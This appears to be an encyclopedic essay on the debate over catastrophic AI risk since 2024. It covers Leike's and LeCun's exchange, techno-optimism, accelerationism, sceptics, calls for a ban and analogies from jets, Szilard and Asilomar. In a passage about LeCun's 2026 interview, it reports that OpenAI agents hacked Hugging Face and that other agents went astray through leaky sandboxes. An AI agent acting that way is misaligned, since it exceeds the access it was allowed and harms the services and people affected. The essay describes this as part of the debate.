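# Techno-optimism and concern about catastrophic AI risk: the public debate since 2024

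## The exchange of May 2024 and what followed

The debate over catastrophic AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and how urgently anyone should work to prevent it. Some people who build AI think the danger is real and close. Others in the field reply that nobody yet knows how to build machines that dangerous. Techno-optimists, who believe that faster technical progress does far more good than harm and that more progress is the best way to solve the problems it causes, usually reject the alarm too. Researchers and philosophers had argued about this for decades before two well-known AI scientists summed up the disagreement in a few sentences on X, formerly Twitter, in May 2024.

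On 17 May Jan Leike explained in a series of posts why he had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he had been head of alignment research until the day before. He wrote that leaving had been one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people "urgently need to figure out how to steer and control" AI systems that are "much smarter than us". He called building such machines "an inherently dangerous endeavor". He had also long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) focuses on his charge that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

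Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that before anyone urgently works out how to control such systems, "we need to have the beginning of a hint of a design" for one that is "smarter than a house cat". He added, "Such a sense of urgency reveals an extremely distorted view of reality." The longer text in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* also compares Leike's demand with a call in 1925 for safe jet airliners. LeCun expected machines to take years to become as smart as cats, and more years to become as smart as people.

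Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, a summary of an interview LeCun gave the Wall Street Journal in October 2024, dates his reply to May, so it came within two weeks of Leike's thread. LeCun meant the comparison with a cat seriously. He told the Journal that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and he thought the leading AI systems of the day, including Meta's, had none of these. He objected to Leike's word "urgently", but his reply still describes years of engineering in which people make AI systems safer as they make them smarter.

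### The two men and the superalignment team

Leike had spent about three years at OpenAI. By his own account, his team there released the first language model trained on human judgements of its answers, a technique OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. From July 2023 he ran OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described the team's purpose as making sure that OpenAI's products "did not destroy humanity". The news site Vox, quoted in Tsai (2024), *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI*, described it less starkly as keeping AI in line with its makers' goals. The team had about twenty people and had given itself four years to solve the main technical problems.

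OpenAI also promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Experiments on large AI models run on expensive specialised chips, and a research group can do little without access to them. The promise was smaller than it sounds, since it covered a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, while the industry's use of computing power was growing very fast. Drawing on a Fortune colleague's reporting, Lazzaro (2024) writes in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that OpenAI never delivered the promised resources. That account fits Leike's thread, in which he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

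Sutskever announced his exit on Tuesday 14 May. Leike followed at once with a two-word post, "I resigned", and gave his reasons in a thread on Friday. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had already left that year, and that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking information. On the day of Leike's thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team, less than a year after founding it. In *Openness on OpenAI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a member of the team, wrote that the company was splitting the group up among its other teams, and that Leike's resignation had shocked him in a way that Sutskever's, six months after a boardroom fight, had not.

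OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied on Saturday 18 May. Axios covered their reply in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They pointed to the precautions their staff had taken with GPT-4, the company's main model at the time, and said they would delay releases if safety required it. Their statement did not mention the promised fifth of computing power.

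At the time of the exchange, LeCun had been at Meta for more than a decade and also taught at New York University. He is best known for the convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise what is in an image by picking out small patterns and combining them into larger ones. Much of modern computer vision depends on it (Brown University, 2026). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their research on deep learning. This method of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data underlies nearly all current AI. The three also shared in the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

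The three laureates disagree about where their work is leading. Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, according to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* Bengio told the Journal that he hopes LeCun is right, but that he wants governments involved in protecting the public rather than leaving it to corporate competition and the profit motive. An outsider therefore cannot settle the disagreement by asking who understands the technology best.

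### What the words mean

Leike's phrase "much smarter than us" describes superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's goal, is a less demanding standard. Definitions vary a good deal, but the term usually means an AI about as capable as a human across most kinds of work.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. Control means people's ability to direct, correct or stop the system, whatever its goals are. Either can exist without the other. Operators can control a badly aligned system if they notice what it is doing and can switch it off, and a well-aligned system might do no harm even if nobody could stop it. Leike was asking for both when he wrote of the need to "steer and control".

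Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. The term excludes fraud, faked pictures and lost jobs, and many people who worry about those harms think catastrophe is far-fetched.

ChatGPT and its rivals are built on language models, AI systems trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act. In the same reply, LeCun warned against confusing these models' superhuman store of knowledge with "actual intelligence". An agent is an AI system that takes actions to reach a goal, for instance by running programs or using websites. In May 2024 agents were still a novelty. The newsletter in which Lazzaro discussed Leike's next job also reported that Claude, the language model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, could now use other software, for example to cancel a subscription when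 a customer typed a request.

### From a quarrel on X to a public dispute

Before the end of May 2024, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission." Former OpenAI executives had founded the company after leaving in 2020, out of concern that OpenAI was putting commerce ahead of safety, but it was also trying to build the most capable AI it could. Leike said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and the use of AI to do alignment research, subjects close to those of his old team. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model, standing in for a human supervisor, trains a stronger one, and researchers look at whether the stronger model learns what the supervisor intended.

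LeCun held his position as well. In the Wall Street Journal interview that October, he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." He later broke with Meta over how to build intelligent machines. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that he was leaving after twelve years to start a company. In an opinion column, *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, Parmy Olson (2025) blamed Meta's chief executive for chasing ChatGPT instead of backing a new line of research. Smith (2025) also saw the move as a sign of a basic disagreement about the path to AGI, and discussed it alongside other upheavals at Meta, which had cut about 600 jobs from its AI division the month before.

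The new company is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris. LeCun is its executive chairman and has kept his professorship at New York University. He had earlier said there was no hint of a design for a smarter system, and by 2026 he was running AMI Labs to develop one. The company develops world models for industry. A world model is an internal model that lets a system predict how its actions will affect its surroundings, which is one of the abilities LeCun says cats have and language models lack.

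Until 2026 the dispute had mostly occupied researchers, executives and the journalists who cover them. It reached a much larger audience when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had quit. Coxon, who said he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous three years, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By "self-improving" he meant AI that helps to build its own, more capable successors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted his most widely shared sentence, which said that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior people who spoke soberly to the press admitted in private that they were afraid. The Philadelphia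 Inquirer (2026) reported that he also urged other staff to reconsider their work.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not a sham. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He was leaving the industry altogether, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, which answers the suspicion that he was advertising its products but has no bearing on whether he was right.

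After Coxon resigned, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. People in the field half jokingly call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A second current employee also said they agreed. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that former lab employees had made claims like Coxon's before, and that he found the replies from current employees more shocking.

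Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day and more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw it than those figures suggest, though the number was still very large for a statement about AI safety. Fortune (2026) reckoned that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference this time to the post's reach and a more receptive public. Emily Forlini (2026), a reporter at the magazine, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the problem.

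Three weeks later LeCun told Forlini in an interview that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), whose title refers to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By then the two sides had actual incidents to argue over. In July OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. LeCun had "zero concerns" about this or the other recent cases of agents going astray. He said the agents had done what people asked, and he blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

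The same autumn the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took up the dispute in an exchange of letters and disagreed about what it would mean for a machine to be much smarter than people. By then people were also arguing about policy, with some calling for pacing, which means limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI without stopping them.

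## The main positions and how they differ

Commentators usually sort the people in this dispute into optimists and "doomers", a mocking name for those who fear that AI will destroy humanity. These labels combine three separate questions: whether anyone can soon build systems far more capable than people, whether people would keep control of them, and whether companies or governments should slow development now. LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen, the best-known techno-optimist, both dismiss the alarm, but for incompatible reasons. LeCun thinks today's systems are a long way from human intelligence, while Andreessen thinks they have already reached it, so news of rapid progress counts against LeCun's argument but not Andreessen's.

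In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) separate the question of whether human-level AI will transform society from the question of whether the change will be good. They argue that the first question comes before the second but gets less attention because extinction makes a better story. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expect the transformation, though Kurzweil looks forward to people merging with machines in the 2040s and Bostrom did much to spread the fear of extinction with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Kurzweil treats the transformation as certain. He argues that each technology levels off but is followed by one that improves faster, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Bostrom thinks the transformation is only likely, because current trends would have to continue and superintelligence would have to be technically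 possible.

When Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, the opposing camp doubted that AI could live up to such expectations. The debate has changed since then. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes two schools of thought in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). One expects AI to keep improving and to bring as big a change as the industrial revolution or the internet, without yet replacing everything people do. The other thinks that superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. In CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), the notice for a talk by Andreessen at a Washington think tank, the organisers treat it as a "settled question" that AI will transform the world. The disagreement now is over how far machines will surpass people, and when.

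### Techno-optimism and its variants

Techno-optimism is much older than the argument about AI, but its usual reference point today is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He thinks everything good depends on economic growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he argues that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. In his view, free markets direct inventors towards what people want, and most of the benefit goes to others. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors capture about 2 per cent of the value they create. He also believes that if technology causes a problem, more technology can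 solve it.

Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

Andreessen has a point about the harm caution can do, since few people count the victims of a technology that never arrived. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the demand that people show a technology to be safe before they use it widely, for holding back nuclear power and leaving the world with dirtier energy. But he counts only the lives lost to delay. If AI could also kill people on a large scale, delay might save lives too, and somebody would have to compare the two numbers. Andreessen does not attempt this in the manifesto. He lists "existential risk" with "sustainability" and "tech ethics"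 among the names of what he calls a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, and on control he simply declares that people will always be "the masters of technology".

Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that AI is mathematics and code that people own and run, and that it has no evolved urge to survive or conquer. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the "just math" argument at a conference in November 2024, although he saw no immediate danger to humanity. AI programs are mathematics, but so is missile guidance software, so the description doesn't show that AI is safe.

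Andreessen describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto's list of enemies, which includes socialism, bureaucracy and central planning, is hard to read as apolitical.

His views on AI have hardened since then. Hale (2026), in *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, reported his claim on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had passed human-level general intelligence about three months earlier. His firm's summary of the conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), describes his long-run forecast as "overwhelmingly positive". He sees AI mainly as a way to give one person abilities that used to take a team of experts. He also now has influence in the US government as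 a member of the president's council of science advisers.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is closely related to techno-optimism. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts, and Andreessen put two of them, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, at the top of his list of "patron saints". He also endorses accelerationism by name, defining it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In practice both camps oppose slowing down, but they differ on what progress is for. The founders of e/acc argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours ever more capable forms of life and intelligence, and some of them did not much mind if machines eventually succeeded people. Andreessen insists that the machines "work for us". He would have to count human extinction as a disaster, so he disagrees with Leike about how likely it is. An accelerationist who welcomes machine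 successors disagrees about values, which evidence about whether people can control AI could not resolve.

Buterin replied to the manifesto within about six weeks, in a 10,000-word essay titled "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). He agreed that technology has usually been very good for humanity. But he thought AI might be an exception, as a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, explained. He proposed speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as air filtering against pandemics and software that is harder to hack, rather than having governments take control of AI for everyone's protection. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" means that the order in which inventions arrive may matter more than their overall speed. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*,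 noted that the stance does not reduce to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster", which makes Buterin hard to place on the third question.

By November 2026 Buterin had become much more critical of the AI companies. He objects to what Scott Alexander calls "plan C", in which companies that care about alignment race ahead of the rest and pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They then use their lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful competitors catch up. Buterin concedes that Alexander means well, but sees little practical difference between plan C and an openly nationalist race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys build the dangerous thing first. He says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

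### Doubts about superintelligence, and a focus on present harms

Michael I. Jordan rejects the alarm but does not share Andreessen's excitement. He is a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley who now studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon at Inria in Paris. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) quotes him calling superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He does not mind people discussing it, but he thinks it does harm when it dominates public debate. He blamed the Hugging Face hack largely on bad engineering, and said that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. He considers the companies' calls for a slowdown "theater" because he thinks the companies intend to carry on and want to control how they are regulated.

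Jordan also summarises Hinton's case for superintelligence and finds no step of it credible. In his account, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain works, can rebuild it in silicon, can copy it as often as they like, and can pool what the copies learn, so that ability grows exponentially. The first step does not quite match Hinton's view, since he said when he left Google in 2023 that he had come to suspect that digital networks learn differently from brains, and perhaps better. Engineers also routinely pool learning when they train a large model as many identical copies on separate chips and keep merging what the copies have learned. Jordan has better grounds for doubting that this must lead to runaway growth.

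Other doubters have different reasons. Steven Pinker questions whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have vastly more of. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect large effects spread over decades. Someone could hold either view and still think AI is important.

Another group of critics objects to both the optimists' promises and the predictions of catastrophe. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and AI in warfare while executives grow extremely rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards the extinction scenario as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Optimists and doomers both tend to leave these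 critics out of their accounts of the debate, since the critics may want tighter limits on the industry than many people who fear extinction do. However, their complaint is about which harms get attention, and it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, because present harms don't make a different future harm less likely.

### Those who think the danger is real

In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman both signed it. The statement was short enough that people with very different plans could agree on it.

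Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere because they expect that anyone who built it with today's methods would lose control of it. They do not claim to know when it would arrive without a ban.

Hinton and Bengio are less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, and neither works for a company racing to build the most capable AI. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design safer AI. Even Jordan makes an exception for him because he works on safety directly. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Their policy views are therefore closer to those of Yudkowsky and Soares than their milder forecasts would suggest.

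Amodei and others at the leading companies accept much of the danger and build the systems anyway. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, asked in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) why anyone who truly believed in such a danger would work on the technology. The usual answer is that someone less careful would get there first. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge foresaw this pressure in 1993 when, as Fisher and Severini recount, he argued that the advantage of superintelligent machines was so great that people would stop at nothing to be first.

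The table gives each position's short answers. Several people in it would want to add a qualification.

| Position | Far beyond people soon? | Would people keep control? | Slow down now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-optimism (Andreessen) | Human level is already here, with much more to come | Yes | No |
| Effective accelerationism | Yes, and the sooner the better | Some do not mind if people lose it | No |
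| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Possibly | Not guaranteed | Speed up defences first; do not race |
| Doubt about superintelligence (LeCun, Jordan) | No | Yes, with good engineering | No |
| Present harms first (Lennard) | A distraction | The worry is the companies in control | Curb the harms AI does today |
| Ban (Yudkowsky, Soares) | Possible, date unknown | No | Stop |
| Independent scientists (Hinton, Bengio) | Quite possibly | Nobody knows how yet | Yes, until it is safe |
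| Builders who warn (Amodei) | Yes | Only if safety work succeeds | Pace it, without a general pause |

### Three people who fit badly

Amodei is the clearest example of someone who is both optimistic about AI and concerned about catastrophic risk. His long October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what could go right. He imagined millions of copies of an AI more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought it might arrive as early as 2026. He argued that it could then fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and bring comparable gains in mental health and in the fight against poverty. Few techno-optimists have published numbers that bold. In the same essay he explained that he usually talks about the risks because he sees them as the main obstacle to that future.

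This position is consistent, because a system able to cure most diseases would also be powerful enough to do enormous damage. A confident yes to the first question therefore implies both greater possible benefits and greater possible harms. His conduct is harder to defend, given what he believes. Fortune (2026) reported that when the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast in August 2026, he replied with a long post on X defending both regulation and his habit of talking about AI's dangers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Buterin objects from the opposite side, arguing that sincere fear makes it stranger to keep building AI.

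Marcus doesn't fit the scheme either, for a different reason. He signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, but two months later he declined to sign the statement on extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), published two days after Coxon's post, he told readers not to worry about humanity vanishing by 2030. Yet he defended Coxon against personal smears, agreed that the leading companies are guilty of hubris, and wrote that superintelligence would "presumably" come eventually. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were, and were superintelligent, he argued, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human, and he had never seen this done well. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far but finds its account of the extinction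 itself weak.

This argument exposes a gap in the second question, because losing control of a system does not by itself explain how extinction would follow. Catastrophic risk, however, also covers mass death and a lasting loss of control that people survive. If Marcus is right, extinction is less likely, but his argument does not make those two outcomes less likely. He still worries about them, and his position shows that a person can want firm regulation of the industry without expecting extinction. On 5 October he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives and said that the White House could not leave the companies to police themselves, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

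Despite his remark about the house cat, LeCun wrote while still at Meta that there was "no doubt" AI systems would one day be more intelligent than people in every domain that people can handle, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. But he expected people to stay in charge. He argued that the urge to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and that the cleverest person in a company is often not the boss. He expected engineers to give the machines their goals and design them to behave like a brilliant member of staff with no wish to take over.

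LeCun and Leike agree that such machines are coming, and the "no" beside LeCun's name in the table refers to timing. His confidence that people can control them also depends on alignment, which nobody has yet worked out for machines far more intelligent than people. LeCun expects engineers to manage it as they develop the design, whereas Leike wanted them to start before the design existed.

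## The argument that control must wait for a design

LeCun's reply to Leike comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers can make a machine safe only once they know its design.
2. Nobody has a design for a system as capable as a cat, let alone a person.
3. Years will pass between the first such design and a system powerful enough to matter.

Therefore nobody needs to work urgently on controlling systems much smarter than people.

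He stated the second and third premises outright, while the first is implicit in his comparison with early aircraft. Without the first, his remark about the cat would show only that dangerous machines are far in the future, and people often have good reason to prepare early for distant dangers.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If safety work has to wait for a design and nobody has one, but a dangerous system could follow within months of the first design, then people can't do anything useful now and won't have time later, which is a reason to be more alarmed. If useful work can begin without a design, the years LeCun expects are enough only if the work takes less time than that, and he doesn't estimate how long it would take. And if somebody already has a design, then by his own reasoning engineers should start now.

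LeCun's first premise, that people can learn to control a machine only after they know how to build it, implies a period when they can build it but can't yet control it. He expects this period to be harmless because the early systems will be weak and engineers will improve them gradually. Someone who doubts this could accept the premise and conclude that nobody should look for the design.

AI developments since 2024 bear mainly on the second and third premises. The first is a claim about how engineers learn, so it can be tested with evidence from older technologies.

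### Jets before the jet engine

LeCun's comparison with a call in 1925 for safe jet airliners is about what engineers could have known at the time. In the longer text on Decision Management Community's site, he argues that it would have been hard to make them safe before anyone had invented the turbojet or flown the Atlantic non-stop. Jets later became safe through decades of careful engineering, he says, without a "magical recipe for safety". He is wrong about the Atlantic, which John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop in 1919, but the error hardly affects his point.

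LeCun had been making comparisons of this kind for years. In a half-joking Facebook post of February 2016, which Luke Muehlhauser reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he likened a machine that takes over the world to a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He said it would take a series of stupid mistakes to build such a thing. In June 2023 he told journalists in Paris that asking how to make AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). TechSpot quotes him adding that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". In an interview with TIME the same year, he set the comparison in 1960 and said it would be stupid to put a thousand people in an untested jet and send it across the Atlantic.

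The examples of the car and the 1960 jet illustrate the claim that competent engineers are prudent enough to fit brakes and run tests. That claim assumes the engineers know what the brakes would be, which Leike and Bengio doubt. Only the versions set in 1925 and 1930 are about what engineers know, so only those support the premise that safety must wait for a design.

The analogy has some force as a point about knowledge. Much of jet safety depends on details that nobody could have studied in 1925, such as how turbine blades behave at very high temperatures or how the skin of a pressurised cabin weakens as it stretches on every flight. An engineer who tried to solve those problems that year would probably have wasted his time.

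Other parts of airline safety are older than the jet. A 1919 international convention already required certificates of airworthiness for aircraft and of competence for their crews, and a 1926 law made the American government responsible for licensing pilots, inspecting aircraft and investigating crashes. Later regulators applied the same kinds of rules to jets. The word "design" is also vaguer than the analogy suggests, since it could mean a plan on paper or a working engine. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, the year LeCun picked, but nobody had a working one then, and Whittle's first engine did not run until 1937.

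LeCun has himself worked on safety without a finished design. He told TIME that nobody had a good design for superintelligence, and in the same answer he proposed a way to make one safe. Engineers would hard-wire a set of objectives so that the system "by construction" could not produce anything that broke its guardrails. He thought writing the guardrails would be a bit like drafting laws for people. In October 2024, five months after his reply to Leike, he lectured at Columbia University on future systems that could reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

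LeCun's defenders can say that he is developing the machine and its safeguards together, as aircraft engineers do. That is a sensible way to work, but it weakens the premise that control must wait for a design, because it means safety work can start from a rough sketch. He also doesn't object to safety work on existing systems. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he agrees with the computer scientist Andrew Ng that "doubling down on AI safety" would be more constructive than a blanket pause.

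### Szilard and the chain reaction

The physicist Leo Szilard acted on the danger of a nuclear bomb years before anyone could build one. In 1934 he secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit further atoms. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission yet, and he did not know which element would work, so he had no design for a bomb.

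Szilard's story appeals to people who want early action on AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, asked the researcher Katja Grace to check whether it is true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilard foresaw that a chain reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention. He had more success persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results, but that effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may have made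 little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

He also got Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Physics World writes that the letter, dated 2 August 1939, eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace is more sceptical, because although Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, she found no sign that the committee was the reason American work later sped up.

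Szilard could act usefully without a design, so the premise is too strong if it means that nothing can be done beforehand. But his options were secrecy and warnings, and neither made a bomb or a reactor safer. His best-known warning also urged a government to take an interest in the weapon before its enemy built one, so an early warning can speed up an arms race as well as slow it. Grace's modest findings are easier to believe because MIRI had good reason to want more encouraging ones.

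### Asilomar and the uses of ignorance

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They worried about turning a harmless microbe into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces both the fear and the excitement to experiments by two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, some of which they abandoned. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

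In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They had very little data. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that "it is this ignorance that has compelled us" to advise considerable caution. The scientists let most of the work go ahead under four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and banned eating and smoking, while the highest required air locks, exit showers and treated exhaust air. They postponed a few experiments, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

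Their precautions differed in how much biologists had to know about the new organisms. Biologists already knew how germs spread, so they could use an air lock to help contain almost any germ, whatever its genes. The participants put more trust in specially weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, but these required more detailed knowledge. Somebody had to build the bacteria first, and Berg and colleagues insisted on rigorous tests before anyone relied on them.

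The feared hazards never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since run hundreds of millions of such experiments without incident. Regulators relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. By 1995, most of the experiments were unregulated and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). Grace, who also studied this case, found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better at the time, though the conference seems to have improved general laboratory safety (MIRI, 2015).

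LeCun could fairly say that parts of this history support his view. The biologists already had the technique and were planning the experiments, rather than preparing for a distant invention. They also deliberately left more speculative issues, such as genetically modifying people, off the agenda. Berg explained that they expected to deal with those issues "as they became imminent and estimable", which is similar to LeCun's approach. But the history also counts against him, because the biologists treated their ignorance as a reason to start with strict controls and loosen them later, which meant pausing some experiments for about seven months.

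AI would be harder to handle this way. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar method would work where economic self-interest or deep moral conflict was involved. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that looked somewhat like AI development, including Szilard and Asilomar, and concluded that self-governance is more likely when a field is small. Molecular biology in 1975 was small enough that much of its leadership could meet in one conference centre, and the researchers had no shareholders.

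### The Collingridge dilemma

LeCun's first premise resembles one half of a well-known problem in the study of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that they are coming and having the power to change course, and that people rarely have both at once. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018), and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted how they would affect city air. By the time everybody knew, decades later, whole economies depended on cars.

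LeCun emphasises the early ignorance, while his opponents emphasise the later loss of control. Generative AI gives his opponents some support. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that generative AI spread faster than policy did, and that many of its risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. The late appearance of these risks also counts against the view that lawmakers could easily have written the right rules in advance.

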